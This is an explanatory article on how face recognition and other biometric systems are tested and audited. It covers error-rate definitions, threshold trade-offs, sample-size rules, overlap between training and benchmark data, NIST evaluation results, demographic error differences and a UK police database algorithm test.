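# Auditing Face Recognition and Biometric Authentication: How Failures in Deployed Systems Are Found and Why Many Are Missed

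## How biometric matching works and what counts as an error

Biometric recognition is the automatic recognition of people by physical or behavioural traits, such as the face, fingerprints, irises or voice. People unlock phones with it, banks use it to check customers who open an account from home, border agencies use it at passport gates, and police forces use it to identify people in photographs. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, date the first paper on automated fingerprint recognition to 1963. Nearly all smartphones now have a face or fingerprint login.

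These systems all compare two samples, such as two photographs, and compute a number for how alike they are. Two pictures of one person are never identical, and strangers can look alike, so some decisions based on this number are wrong. Much of biometric testing consists of counting these errors, but the best-known error rates exclude some of the failures that users encounter.

The comparison serves two tasks. In verification (1:1), the system compares a person with the one identity they claim. Authentication, such as logging in to a bank account, normally works this way. In identification (1:N), the system compares a face with a gallery, a collection of many people's images, to find out whose face it is. Police use identification when they compare a suspect's picture with custody photographs.

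### One selfie login, step by step

A bank customer who wants to log in with her face must first enrol. The app photographs her, and the bank or her phone keeps the result as a reference. Some people cannot enrol because the camera cannot get a good enough picture or because the new reference fails to match them when the system tests it. The login then follows a series of steps, which ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for measuring biometric accuracy, describes in much the same order.

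The phone's camera takes one or more frames. Poor light, a smeared lens or a tilted head can spoil them. Skin that reflects less light can also come out underexposed, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Software then looks for the face in the frame and crops the picture around it. It may find no face, or choose the wrong one if somebody is standing behind the customer.

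The software then checks image quality, rejecting blurred or dark pictures and usually prompting the customer to try again. Next, a liveness check, also called presentation attack detection (PAD), looks for signs that the camera is pointed at a printed photograph, a screen or a mask instead of a living face. It can miss a fake or mistake the real customer for one. If capture, face detection or the quality check leaves no image fit to compare, the system refuses the customer without making a comparison, which is called a failure to acquire.

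If a picture is not rejected, a neural network converts it into a template, which is a vector of typically a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network so that pictures of the same person produce vectors that are close together and pictures of different people produce vectors that are far apart. This training does not work equally well for everyone. If the training images included few faces from some group, the network may produce vectors that are too close together for different members of that group.

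The system now compares the new template with the reference and produces a similarity score. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The score is not a probability, so 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the two pictures show the same person. Each developer picks its own scale, and NIST gives examples that run from 0 to 1 and from 300 to 10,000. A reference photograph that is ten years old lowers the score, and an identical twin at the camera can score as high as the customer would.

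Finally, the system declares a match if the similarity score is at or above a set threshold, and the bank decides whether to allow the login. The bank may reject a login despite a match if it comes from a phone the bank doesn't recognize, and it may let the user try again after a non-match.

A customer who runs out of attempts needs a fallback. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which govern the US federal government's online services, require operators to always offer a non-biometric alternative. They also allow only five failed attempts in a row, or ten if the system has an adequate liveness check, before the system must impose delays. The fallback is also a source of error. Without a fallback, a customer with a bad photograph loses access to her account, and a weak fallback, such as a question about her mother's maiden name, gives an impostor an easier way in than the face check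 does.

When someone opens an account, the software must also check an identity document and compare the selfie with the photograph on it. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues tested such products in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* and counted every refusal of a genuine person as an error, whichever component caused it. A test of the matching algorithm alone misses every refusal that happens before the software computes a match score.

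Fingerprint, iris and voice systems share this structure, which Jain and colleagues describe for faces, fingers and irises as a sensor, a feature extractor and a matcher. A fingerprint system may record the points where ridges end or fork, and an iris system turns the texture of the eye into a binary code. Dry or wet fingers blur a print, eyelashes and reflections hide parts of the iris, and a cold or a noisy street changes a voice recording. In the long-term studies that Jain and colleagues review, fingerprint and iris matching stayed stable over the years, while face matching got worse as the time between the two pictures grew. The NIST guidelines forbid the use of voice for authentication.

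### The two basic errors and the threshold

A mated comparison compares two samples from the same person, and a non-mated comparison compares samples from two different people. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated comparisons that the system wrongly declares non-matches. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated comparisons that it wrongly declares matches.

Both kinds of error depend on the threshold. In an invented example, a tester runs ten mated comparisons, which score 97, 94, 91, 88, 85, 81, 76, 70, 63 and 48, and ten non-mated comparisons, which score 72, 61, 52, 44, 39, 33, 27, 21, 15 and 9. The two lists overlap, so no threshold separates them.

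| Threshold | Mated scores below it | FNMR | Non-mated scores at or above it | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 10% | 72, 61, 52 | 30% |
| 65 | 63, 48 | 20% | 72 | 10% |
| 75 | 70, 63, 48 | 30% | none | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 75 removes all three false matches and adds two false non-matches. The 0% FMR means only that ten comparisons produced no false match. Showing a rate of one in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of comparisons. The threshold in use is the system's operating point, and practitioners usually state it as the FMR it was chosen to reach. An FNMR reported without an operating point is nearly worthless, because anyone can reduce it by lowering the threshold. ISO and IEC therefore require testers to report the two rates together.

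For logins, operators usually choose a high threshold, because a wrongly rejected customer can try again, while a wrongly accepted impostor gains access to the account. The NIST guidelines require a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000 or better and recommend a false non-match rate under 5%. The system must meet the FMR requirement for every demographic group with a single fixed threshold. If one group has a higher FMR than the others, the operator has to set the threshold high enough for that group, so everyone else gets a stricter check than they would otherwise need and is falsely rejected more often.

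The FMR also depends on which strangers the tester pairs up. A young woman from Poland and an old man from Kenya will rarely produce a high score, so a test full of such pairs gives a misleadingly low FMR. NIST recommends pairing people of similar age, sex and ethnicity, which also better reflects cases like someone borrowing a relative's passport. Even then, the FMR only measures how often the system mistakes one person for another when people present their own faces and don't try to deceive it. Separate tests are needed to measure how often people succeed by holding up a photograph or wearing a mask.

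Failures to acquire sit outside both rates, because they produce no score. ISO/IEC bring them back in with the false reject rate (FRR), the share of genuine login transactions that end in refusal. If a transaction consists of one attempt and FTAR is the failure-to-acquire rate, then

FRR = FTAR + FNMR × (1 − FTAR).

The corresponding false accept rate is FMR × (1 − FTAR), since the system also keeps out an impostor whose picture it cannot use. Ranking products by FRR instead of FNMR can reverse their order. For example, a product with an FTAR of 1% and an FNMR of 3% has an FRR of 4.0%. Another product with a stricter quality check, an FTAR of 10% and an FNMR of 1% has an FRR of 10.9%, although its FNMR is only a third of the first product's. The FRR also leaves out people who could not enrol at all, and ISO/IEC describe generalised rates that include them.

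Repeated attempts within a login are not independent, so multiplying their failure rates does not give the failure rate for the whole login. If each attempt failed 5% of the time independently, all three attempts would fail about once in 8,000 logins. But a customer who fails because of a lamp behind her will probably fail again a few seconds later. ISO/IEC therefore require testers to measure whole transactions directly. Errors also cluster by person. Researchers call people with an unusually high personal FNMR "goats" and people whose references are falsely matched unusually often "lambs". An average FNMR of 2% may mean that everyone fails occasionally, or that most people never fail and a few fail nearly every time.

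### From one comparison to a search of many

In an identification search, the software has many chances to be wrong. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return someone above the threshold. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them.

The FPIR follows from the FMR in a few steps. Suppose the person is not in a gallery of N references, and the software compares the picture with each of them. Every comparison is non-mated, so each one stays below the threshold, as it should, with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N stay below it with probability (1 − FMR)^N. A false positive occurs whenever at least one does not, and so

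FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

With an FMR of one in a million and a gallery of 180,000 people, the probability that a search for someone not in the gallery returns nobody is (0.999999)^180,000, or about 0.835. The FPIR is therefore about 16.5%, or roughly one such search in six. For small values, N × FMR approximates the FPIR; here it gives 18%, which is slightly too high. At an FMR of one in 10,000, the rate that the NIST guidelines accept for a login, a gallery of about 7,000 gives such a search about a 50% chance of a false positive. An operator with 180,000 references who wanted only one false positive per thousand such searches would need an FMR of about one in 180 million, and would miss more true matches as a result.

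The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that one FMR holds for all of them. ISO/IEC publishes measured curves for a face recognition system with galleries of 16,000 to about 691,000 people, and the formula was approximately right for these. It can fail for at least two technical reasons. Some developers adjust each score using the other scores from the same search. Others do not run N comparisons but search an index that leads quickly to the most similar entries, and with such methods the FPIR may stay flat as the gallery grows while the misses increase. A tester therefore has to measure error rates on full searches and treat the formula as a first estimate.

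The assumption of a single FMR fails more often. A demographic differential is a difference in error rate between groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or skin tone. Searching a gallery magnifies it. NIST gives a toy example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the gallery, an FMR of one in 100,000 between women and one in 10 million between men, and no false matches between the sexes. The FPIR is about 18% for women and 0.8% for men, even though women make up a fifth of the gallery. Both FMRs would easily meet a requirement written for logins.

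How much harm a given FPIR does depends on how many of the people passing the camera are not in the gallery. At a boarding gate, nearly everyone is in the gallery, so there are few chances for a false positive. A watchlist camera at a stadium scans tens of thousands of people a day, almost none of them on the list, so nearly every search could produce a false alarm. In many police searches, investigators have traditionally used no threshold and received a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as the top eight. If the person is not in the gallery, all eight are wrong. The FPIR is therefore 1 whatever software is used, and whether someone is misidentified depends on the people who review the list.

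### Three kinds of test, and what an audit adds

ISO/IEC distinguish three types of evaluation. A technology evaluation runs an algorithm on stored images. The tester knows who is in each image, apart from labelling mistakes, and can repeat the test exactly or run millions of comparisons overnight. But because the images already exist, the test can't measure how often a system fails to capture one. A scenario evaluation has volunteers use a complete system in a setting that imitates the intended use. It tests the camera, the on-screen instructions and how people behave when they try to follow them, but it allows far fewer comparisons and can't be repeated as exactly.

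An operational evaluation measures a system in real use, with its actual users. People usually want to know how a system performs under these conditions, but they are the hardest to measure because the tester often does not know who the users really were. The log entry for an acceptance looks the same whether the customer or her sister was holding the phone. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, privacy and user acceptance from all three types of evaluation.

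Each of these tests produces a rate. An audit also compares that rate with a stated standard, examines the configuration the operator has deployed, and makes someone accountable for the result.

An auditor needs a norm to judge whether an error rate is a pass or a failure. Suppose a face login has an FNMR of 2% at an average FMR of one in 10,000, but an FMR of one in 2,000 among older women. This result is mixed, but under the NIST guidelines, which require an FMR of at most one in 10,000 for all groups, it is a failure if age groups count. The guidelines name only sex and skin tone as categories that testers must consider, so an auditor has to settle such points before measuring. Certification bodies settle some of them when they turn rules into checklists. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative,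 which certifies identity services, has published assessment criteria for the new guidelines.

The deployed configuration includes the threshold, the software version, the camera, the quality settings, the number of attempts and, for a search, the gallery. A good laboratory result for the same product under other settings does not show that the deployed system performs as well. Score scales often change between versions of one algorithm, so an operator who installs an update and keeps the old threshold may unknowingly change the operating point.

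It is often unclear who is responsible for a system's errors. According to NIST, operators often use the threshold recommended by the developer or supplier, who has often calibrated it in internal trials, possibly on a different mix of people. If false matches are more common than expected, the operator can blame the supplier's advice, while the supplier can blame the difference in population. Auditors have to name the party that must change the threshold, repair the fallback or switch the system off.

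## Public benchmarks and the statistics of rare errors

The cheapest technology evaluation uses a public benchmark, a collection of labelled photographs with a fixed list of pairs to compare. The best-known face benchmark is Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which holds 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people. Its standard test has 6,000 pairs, half of which show the same person, and the score is the percentage of pairs that the software classifies correctly. In *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) retrained six leading methods under identical conditions, and all six scored between 99.75% and 99.83%, a range of about five pairs.

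Such a score gives little information about a login. The NIST guidelines require an FMR of one in 10,000, down from one in 1,000 according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. At that rate, LFW's 3,000 non-mated pairs would contain 0.3 false matches on average, so most runs would show none. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, note that NIST reports its visa and border tests at a much lower FMR of one in a million, and that searches of large galleries may need one in 100 million or less.

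### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a tester runs n independent non-mated comparisons and sees no false match. If the true FMR is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The highest FMR still compatible with it at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Testers call this the rule of 3. Iyer (2015), a statistician at NIST, gives the example of 1,000 comparisons without a false match, which support a claim of 0.3% or less. For only ten comparisons, the exact formula allows a true FMR of up to 26%. A claim of one in a million needs three million independent comparisons without a single false match, and a system whose true FMR is exactly one in a million would fail that test 95% of the time.

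To estimate a rate instead of bounding it, the tester needs some errors to count. If a test produces k independent errors on average, the count typically varies by about √k from one test to the next, so the relative uncertainty is about 1/√k. This is the basis of the rule of 30, proposed by the speech researcher George Doddington. With at least 30 errors, the tester can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. For example, 30 false non-matches in 3,000 independent comparisons put the FNMR between 0.7% and 1.3%. Computer vision researchers often use a looser rule of ten, which leaves an uncertainty of about ±62% at 95% confidence. Iyer warns against testing until 30 errors occur. The tester should set the number of comparisons beforehand by dividing 30 by the target rate.

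Since G people form G(G − 1)/2 different pairs, each rule also implies a minimum number of people. Dai and colleagues calculated these minimums on the assumption that all pairs are independent:

| Target FMR | Comparisons, rule of ten | People, rule of ten | Comparisons, rule of 30 | People, rule of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 448 | 300,000 | 776 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 1,415 | 3 million | 2,450 |
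| 1 in a million | 10 million | 4,473 | 30 million | 7,747 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 billion | 44,722 | 3 billion | 77,461 |

Many published results fall short of such standards. *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) examined results on 62 datasets covering faces, fingerprints, irises, heartbeat recordings and other traits. For 11 of the FMRs and 18 of the FNMRs, the uncertainty was more than half the reported value. Relative uncertainty was generally lower for face datasets because they are larger, but LFW and the benchmarks derived from it were exceptions.

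### Pairs that share a person

These rules assume independent comparisons, but benchmark comparisons are not independent. Suppose a benchmark has ten photographs each of Anna and Bella, who look alike. Comparing every photograph of Anna with every photograph of Bella gives 100 non-mated comparisons, and software that confuses the two women may produce 100 false matches that all come from one resemblance.

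Counting pairs of people instead of pairs of photographs removes this problem, but the pairs still overlap, because each person in a test of 1,000 people belongs to 999 pairs. If the software confuses Anna with many strangers, she may cause dozens of false matches, and a test without her would give a much lower FMR. Researchers call people like her "wolves". *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) therefore advises testers to recruit as many people as they can before collecting more samples from each. Ten pairs of samples from each of 100 people give less certainty than one pair from each of 1,000.

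Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give a formula for the effect. Let Y₁₂ be the share of comparisons between person 1 and person 2 that falsely match. If everyone has the same number of images, the variance of the measured FMR is

Var(measured FMR) = [2 / (G(G − 1))] · Var(Y₁₂) + [4(G − 2) / (G(G − 1))] · Cov(Y₁₂, Y₁₃).

The first term is the variance that independent pairs of people would have, and it shrinks with the square of G. The covariance in the second term is positive if someone who falsely matches one stranger is more likely to match another. That term shrinks only in proportion to G, so it can dominate in a large test.

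The effective number of comparisons turns this variance back into a count. It is the number of independent comparisons that would give an equally precise estimate:

N_eff = p(1 − p) / Var(measured FMR).

N_eff is about G(G − 1)/2 with no covariance and falls to about G/2 with the strongest possible covariance, as if the tester could use each person in only one comparison.

Confidence intervals that ignore the covariance are too narrow. Fogliato and colleagues simulated small tests, typically with 50 people and five images each, and measured how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true rate. Intervals that treated all comparisons as independent missed the true FMR too often, and became less reliable as the number of people grew. The subsets bootstrap and the two-level bootstrap, two methods from the face recognition literature, estimate uncertainty by recalculating the rate on many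 random redraws of the same data. Their FMR intervals were also too narrow. In one simulation, these methods would have led a tester to rank one of two equally accurate algorithms below the other.

Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard formula for small proportions, with a variance that includes the covariance term. Some better-designed bootstraps work well when errors are plentiful but fail when they are very rare. If the data contain no errors, no resample contains any either, and the interval has zero width. The adjusted Wilson interval also performed better at low error rates on MORPH, a collection of about 400,000 police photographs, though it sometimes missed the true rate more often than it should. This may be because photographs from the same day share a camera and lighting, so even comparisons with no person in common may be related.

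Dependence also causes errors when operators choose a threshold from their own data. They usually set it so that the share of non-mated pairs scoring above it equals the target false accept rate. Khazem (2026) did this in *Identities, Not Pairs* and found that the false accept rate on new identities reached 2.87 times the target. A more cautious method, meant to meet the target in 95% of calibrations, missed it in up to 55%. Khazem used images of products, birds, cars, clothes and landmarks, so these figures may not hold for faces, but face data have the same problem of a few identities that resemble many others.

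### What IJB-C can measure

IJB-C, a larger benchmark released by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, contains images and video of 3,531 people. Its official test combines images of the same person into templates and specifies 15,638,932 non-mated comparisons between them. Researchers routinely report results on it at an FMR of one in a million. One published model has an FNMR of 3.6% at an FMR of one in 10,000 and 9.6% at one in a million.

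The rule of ten requires 10 million independent comparisons for an FMR of one in a million. IJB-C has too few people to provide them, although it appears to have enough comparisons. Its 3,531 people form only 3,531 × 3,530 / 2 = 6,232,215 different pairs. Even if all these pairs were independent, the benchmark would need 4,473 people to satisfy the rule of ten, or 7,747 to satisfy the rule of 30.

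Dai and colleagues measured the effective number directly. They ran a public face recognition model on the official comparisons, redrew the set of people 1,000 times and calculated how much the FMR varied. The last column below multiplies the effective number by the FMR:

| FMR | Effective number of comparisons | False matches observed | Equivalent independent false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.21 million | 1,563 | 121 |
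| 1 in 100,000 | 1.54 million | 156 | 15 |
| 1 in a million | 2.70 million | 15 | 2.7 |

The 15 false matches at one in a million are therefore equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 3.9. IJB-C can support an FMR of one in 100,000 under the rule of ten, and one in 10,000 under the rule of 30. The effective number of comparisons rises at lower FMRs because the same person is less likely to cause several false matches. Fallahi and colleagues had put the lowest reportable FMR for IJB-C at about six in 100,000. They treated the comparisons as independent, which makes a benchmark look more precise than it is, but they also required about 1,000 errors instead of ten or 30. As a result, their limit was close to the one based on the effective number.

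A tester with too few people can also extrapolate. iTeh Standards' *Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* describes an international standard for doing this. The tester fits a statistical model to the highest non-mated scores and uses it to estimate FMRs beyond the range of the data. The estimate is reliable only if the model still holds there. Identical twins or mislabelled photographs could make the estimate badly wrong.

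### People who appear in both training and test data

Even a large benchmark can give misleadingly good scores if the software was trained on the same people. Researchers build many training sets and benchmarks from web photographs of celebrities, so overlap is common. Wu and colleagues searched for LFW images in MS1MV2, a widely used training set, and had annotators check the two closest matches for each. Of the LFW people they examined, 46.93% were also in MS1MV2.

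To measure the effect, they trained six methods on versions of MS1MV2 with and without those people. Accuracy on LFW changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. On a harder version with artificial masks over the faces, overlap raised the accuracy of all six methods by at most about one percentage point. Accuracy on 6,000 pairs cannot show whether the effect is also small at an FMR of one in a million.

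In November 2026, Dai and colleagues published a study of that question. They had trained a model on WebFace42M, which has 42 million images of about two million people, and wanted to know which people in common test sets it had already seen. They kept one template for each person in WebFace42M and compared every test person with all the templates, using a separate model trained on different data. A high score for the closest match suggests that the person is in the training set, but among two million strangers somebody will usually look fairly similar. To allow for this, they took 4,000 people from WebFace42M, hid each one's own template and searched for the closest stranger. Only 0.1% of these searches produced a score above 0.5208, so they flagged test people whose closest match scored higher.

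The researchers flagged 510 of the 3,567 people they counted in IJB-C's files (14.3%) as also appearing in WebFace42M, although WebFace42M's creators had reported removing people who appear in IJB-C. An annotator then examined 100 of these flags. In 42 cases the training image was unusable, for example because it was blank or badly blurred. Of the other 58 flags, 40 were correct. After weighting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 69.2% of flags were correct, which means that about 9.9% of IJB-C's people were in WebFace42M. The estimated share of correct flags would be 50.7% if all the unusable cases were wrong and 79.5% if all were right.

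The cut-off was meant to produce about four false flags among 3,567 people, but the manual check implies that it produced more than 150, so it was much less reliable on IJB-C's images than in calibration. Bad training images probably explain part of the difference, since a blank or blurred image can resemble many faces. Thirty training images accounted for 184 of the flags.

To measure error rates, Dai and colleagues used MS1MV3, a cleaned-up relative of MS1MV2. It contains 93,431 people, enough to measure lower FMRs than IJB-C allows. They flagged 88.6% of these people as present in WebFace42M. They tested the same model on everyone and again after removing the flagged people and duplicate identities, which left 10,102 people. They reset the threshold for each test to reach the target FMR.

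| FMR | FNMR, everyone | FNMR, flagged people removed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in a million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

The smaller number of people does not explain the increase. Twenty random subsets of the same size had FNMRs between 1.24% and 1.87% at an FMR of one in a million. Removing only the duplicates reduced the FNMR slightly, to 1.24%.

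A lowered threshold explains much of the difference. Training pushes the templates of different people apart, but only for people in the training set. Ozturk and Marcel (2026) measured how differently the templates of familiar and unfamiliar people cluster in 180 models, in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition Models*. In the study by Dai and colleagues, the non-mated scores of the two groups were nearly identical except among the most similar pairs. One in 1,000 pairs scored above about 0.15 in both groups, but one in a million scored above 0.31 for familiar people and above 0.53 for unfamiliar people.

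A tester aiming for an FMR of one in a million sets the threshold by these extreme scores. With the familiar people included, a threshold of 0.34 was high enough, but without them it had to be 0.53. Unfamiliar people also had lower mated scores, so their FNMR was already 4.72% at 0.34, compared with 1.38% for everyone. Raising the threshold to 0.53 increased their FNMR to 19.14%. At an FMR of one in 10,000, the two thresholds were almost the same, so nearly all of the increase in FNMR came from the lower mated scores.

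Most users of a deployed system are not in its training data, so an operator who takes a threshold from a benchmark that overlaps with that data will get more false matches than expected. Correcting the threshold will then turn away more genuine users. Overlap can also distort comparisons between products. On the full MS1MV3 test, a public model had 3.2 times the FNMR of the researchers' own model at an FMR of one in a million, but only 1.5 times after they removed the flagged people.

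The factor of 13.9 should not be used to correct published scores, because it comes from a test set where almost nine in ten people were flagged, while the confirmed overlap in IJB-C is closer to one in ten. All the models in the comparison were trained on WebFace data, and unlike Wu and colleagues, Dai and colleagues did not retrain them without the overlapping people. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 11.5 to 17.2. Other researchers can no longer download WebFace42M to repeat the audit.

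Image quality may also explain some of the increase. Someone with poor photographs is less likely to match her own training image, so the audit is more likely to leave her in the "unfamiliar" group by mistake. Dias and colleagues, in *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026), found badly cropped and invalid images in MS1MV3. Such images can lower mated scores and raise non-mated ones, just as unfamiliarity does. Ozturk and Marcel found that differences in pose, age, image quality and ethnicity exaggerate the apparent gap between familiar and unfamiliar people. The random subsets do not rule this out, because Dai and colleagues matched them for size, not image quality.

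### From a benchmark score to a deployed system

At very low FMRs, a few labelling mistakes can determine the result. MS1MV3 contains copies of the same photograph under different names, and the test treats these as non-mated pairs with perfect scores. To reach an FMR of one in ten million, Dai and colleagues had to set the threshold so high that the FNMR was 72%. After they removed duplicates, the FNMR fell to 3.6%.

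The choice of photographs can matter more than overlap. Dai and colleagues also built a test of 150,000 people that excluded everyone they had flagged as present in a public model's training data. At an FMR of one in a million, the model's FNMR was 18.5% with four random photographs of each person, but 0.85% with the first four in each person's folder, because those photographs were more alike. Neither figure predicts how often a bank will reject its customers' selfies.

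A benchmark is most useful for comparing algorithms. If neither algorithm was trained on the people in the test, and the difference between their results is larger than the uncertainty, the tester can conclude that one works better on those photographs, though it may not be the better product. Mansfield and Wayman point out that a system's camera, instructions and quality checks are designed to work together, so a test on stored images can favour some systems over others. They also note that once a test is large enough, unrepresentative people or conditions cause more error in its results than its limited size does. For example, a benchmark made up of celebrity photographs would not become representative of a bank's customers if more celebrities were added.

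An average score also cannot show that a system meets the NIST requirement for every demographic group. Under the rule of 30, a tester would need at least 776 people in each group, and more after accounting for dependence between pairs. If the tester uses public photographs, they must also check that the developer has not trained on them. NIST avoids much of this problem by testing algorithms on private images.

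## Government tests on private image sets

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) tests algorithms on photographs that their developers cannot obtain. US agencies took them of visa applicants, travellers and arrested people in the course of their work. Developers submit software free of charge, and NIST runs it on the images and records similarity scores without examining how the software computes them.

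For verification, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce a fixed FMR on the test images, such as one in a million, and reports the FNMR at that threshold. This makes algorithms comparable even though their score scales differ. The image sets are large enough to measure such low rates. The rule of 30 requires at least 7,747 people for an FMR of one in a million, and the border and police sets each include more than a million.

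In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a NIST scientist who works on the evaluation, stressed that it does not certify products. Developers may even submit prototypes that nobody can buy.

### The 2026 results

NIST updates its results several times a year. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page by a participating developer, summarises them as of 19 October 2026, when NIST's table listed one algorithm from each of 451 developers. The "best" column below gives the lowest FNMR among these algorithms.

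| Photographs compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police photographs | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two police photographs, 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa and border | 1 in a million | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border, head turned at least 45° further in one | 1 in a million | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in a million | 0.28% | 4.70% |
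| Border and kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Accuracy depends heavily on how the picture is taken. Border officers point a webcam at each traveller, but the kiosks take pictures unattended. Many kiosk pictures show a face tilted downwards, and some cut off part of the face or include other people in the background. The lowest FNMR is about 12 times as high with kiosk pictures as with two border photographs, even though the kiosk test allows ten times as many false matches. Of the six tests, the kiosk test is closest to an unsupervised login, although a phone user can move the camera and try again.

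The choice of algorithm also matters, especially with difficult pictures. When both images are border photographs, the median FNMR is about 17 times the best. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an algorithm in 112th place on this test in March 2026 had an FNMR of 1.08%, about four times the best rate in October. Among the leaders, a higher rank may mean only one or two fewer rejections per 10,000 comparisons.

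NIST runs a separate track for identification. It measures how often the right person comes first in the results, which matters when investigators review a list. It also measures how often the right person scores above a threshold that keeps false positives rare, which matters when a gate opens automatically. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had come first in most of these tests, including searches of a gallery of 12 million people. Such a ranking can help a buyer make a shortlist, but the buyer still needs error rates for the intended cameras, gallery and threshold.

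### Differences between demographic groups

In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people to measure how error rates differ between demographic groups. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

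On high-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Women had higher rates than men, and children and old people had higher rates than middle-aged adults. A few identification algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so large differences are avoidable.

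False negatives depended more on how the photographs were taken. In US police photographs, which follow a standard set-up designed to work across races, white and Black people had the lowest rates. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean tended to have higher rates than others.

Grother and colleagues used the same threshold for everyone, as most real systems do. Most academic studies had compared groups at the same FMR, which amounts to giving each group its own threshold. That method hides differences in false matches and produces FNMRs that users of a real system would not experience.

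NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, now gives such results for each algorithm in the verification track. NIST divides people into 50 groups by sex, five age ranges and five regions of birth, and compares images of different people only within the same group. It lists the lowest and highest group FMRs, their ratio and several measures of spread. The threshold gives an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000.

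An overall rate can hide very high rates in some groups. Grother shows results for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. At the same nominal FMR of 0.00003, about one in 16,000 comparisons between Polish men aged 20 to 35 produced a false match. The rate was about one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. If a bank used this threshold, its FMR for these Nigerian women would be about 140 times the limit in the NIST guidelines, even though the bank might think it was being three times as strict as the guidelines require.

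For the false non-match rates in the table, NIST uses different photographs and a stricter threshold, comparing airport entry pictures with high-quality portraits at an overall FMR of one in 100,000. The table's two error rates therefore have different operating points, and a buyer who combines them would be describing a system that NIST did not test.

For identification, NIST searches 858,098 application photographs against a gallery of about 350,000 people. In examples NIST highlights, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. These figures partly reflect the makeup of the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women.

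The two effects can be roughly separated by assuming that false matches occur only within each group and that the FPIR is proportional to the number of people compared. East Asian women have 3.4 times as many potential false matches as East European women, which leaves an FMR about 60 times as high. West African women have only 0.38 times as many, so an FPIR 19 times that of East European women implies an FMR about 50 times as high. The two FPIR ratios differ by a factor of more than ten, but the FMR ratios are similar. NIST therefore warns against applying FPIRs from this gallery to others.

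### The algorithm in the Police National Database

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested an algorithm that police were already using to search the Police National Database for people in photographs. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the algorithm, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID.

The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers. Most came from agencies for actors and extras, and the rest were police cadets. It added a custody-style photograph of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody photographs, known as filler images, with about 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic category (Asian, Black or White). The laboratory then ran 3,513 mated searches, using selfies and other pictures of the volunteers, and 3,914 non-mated searches, for which it left the volunteer's own reference photograph out of the gallery.

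Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches. The laboratory also measured both kinds of error at several thresholds:

| Threshold | Mated searches that returned the right person | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed all false positives but increased the share of missed matches from 1% to about 8%. The police, not the laboratory, decide which error matters more.

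The errors fell unevenly across groups:

| Group | Volunteers | FPIR at 0.8 | Right person returned at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 168 | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 98 | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 111 | 5.5% | 86.9% |
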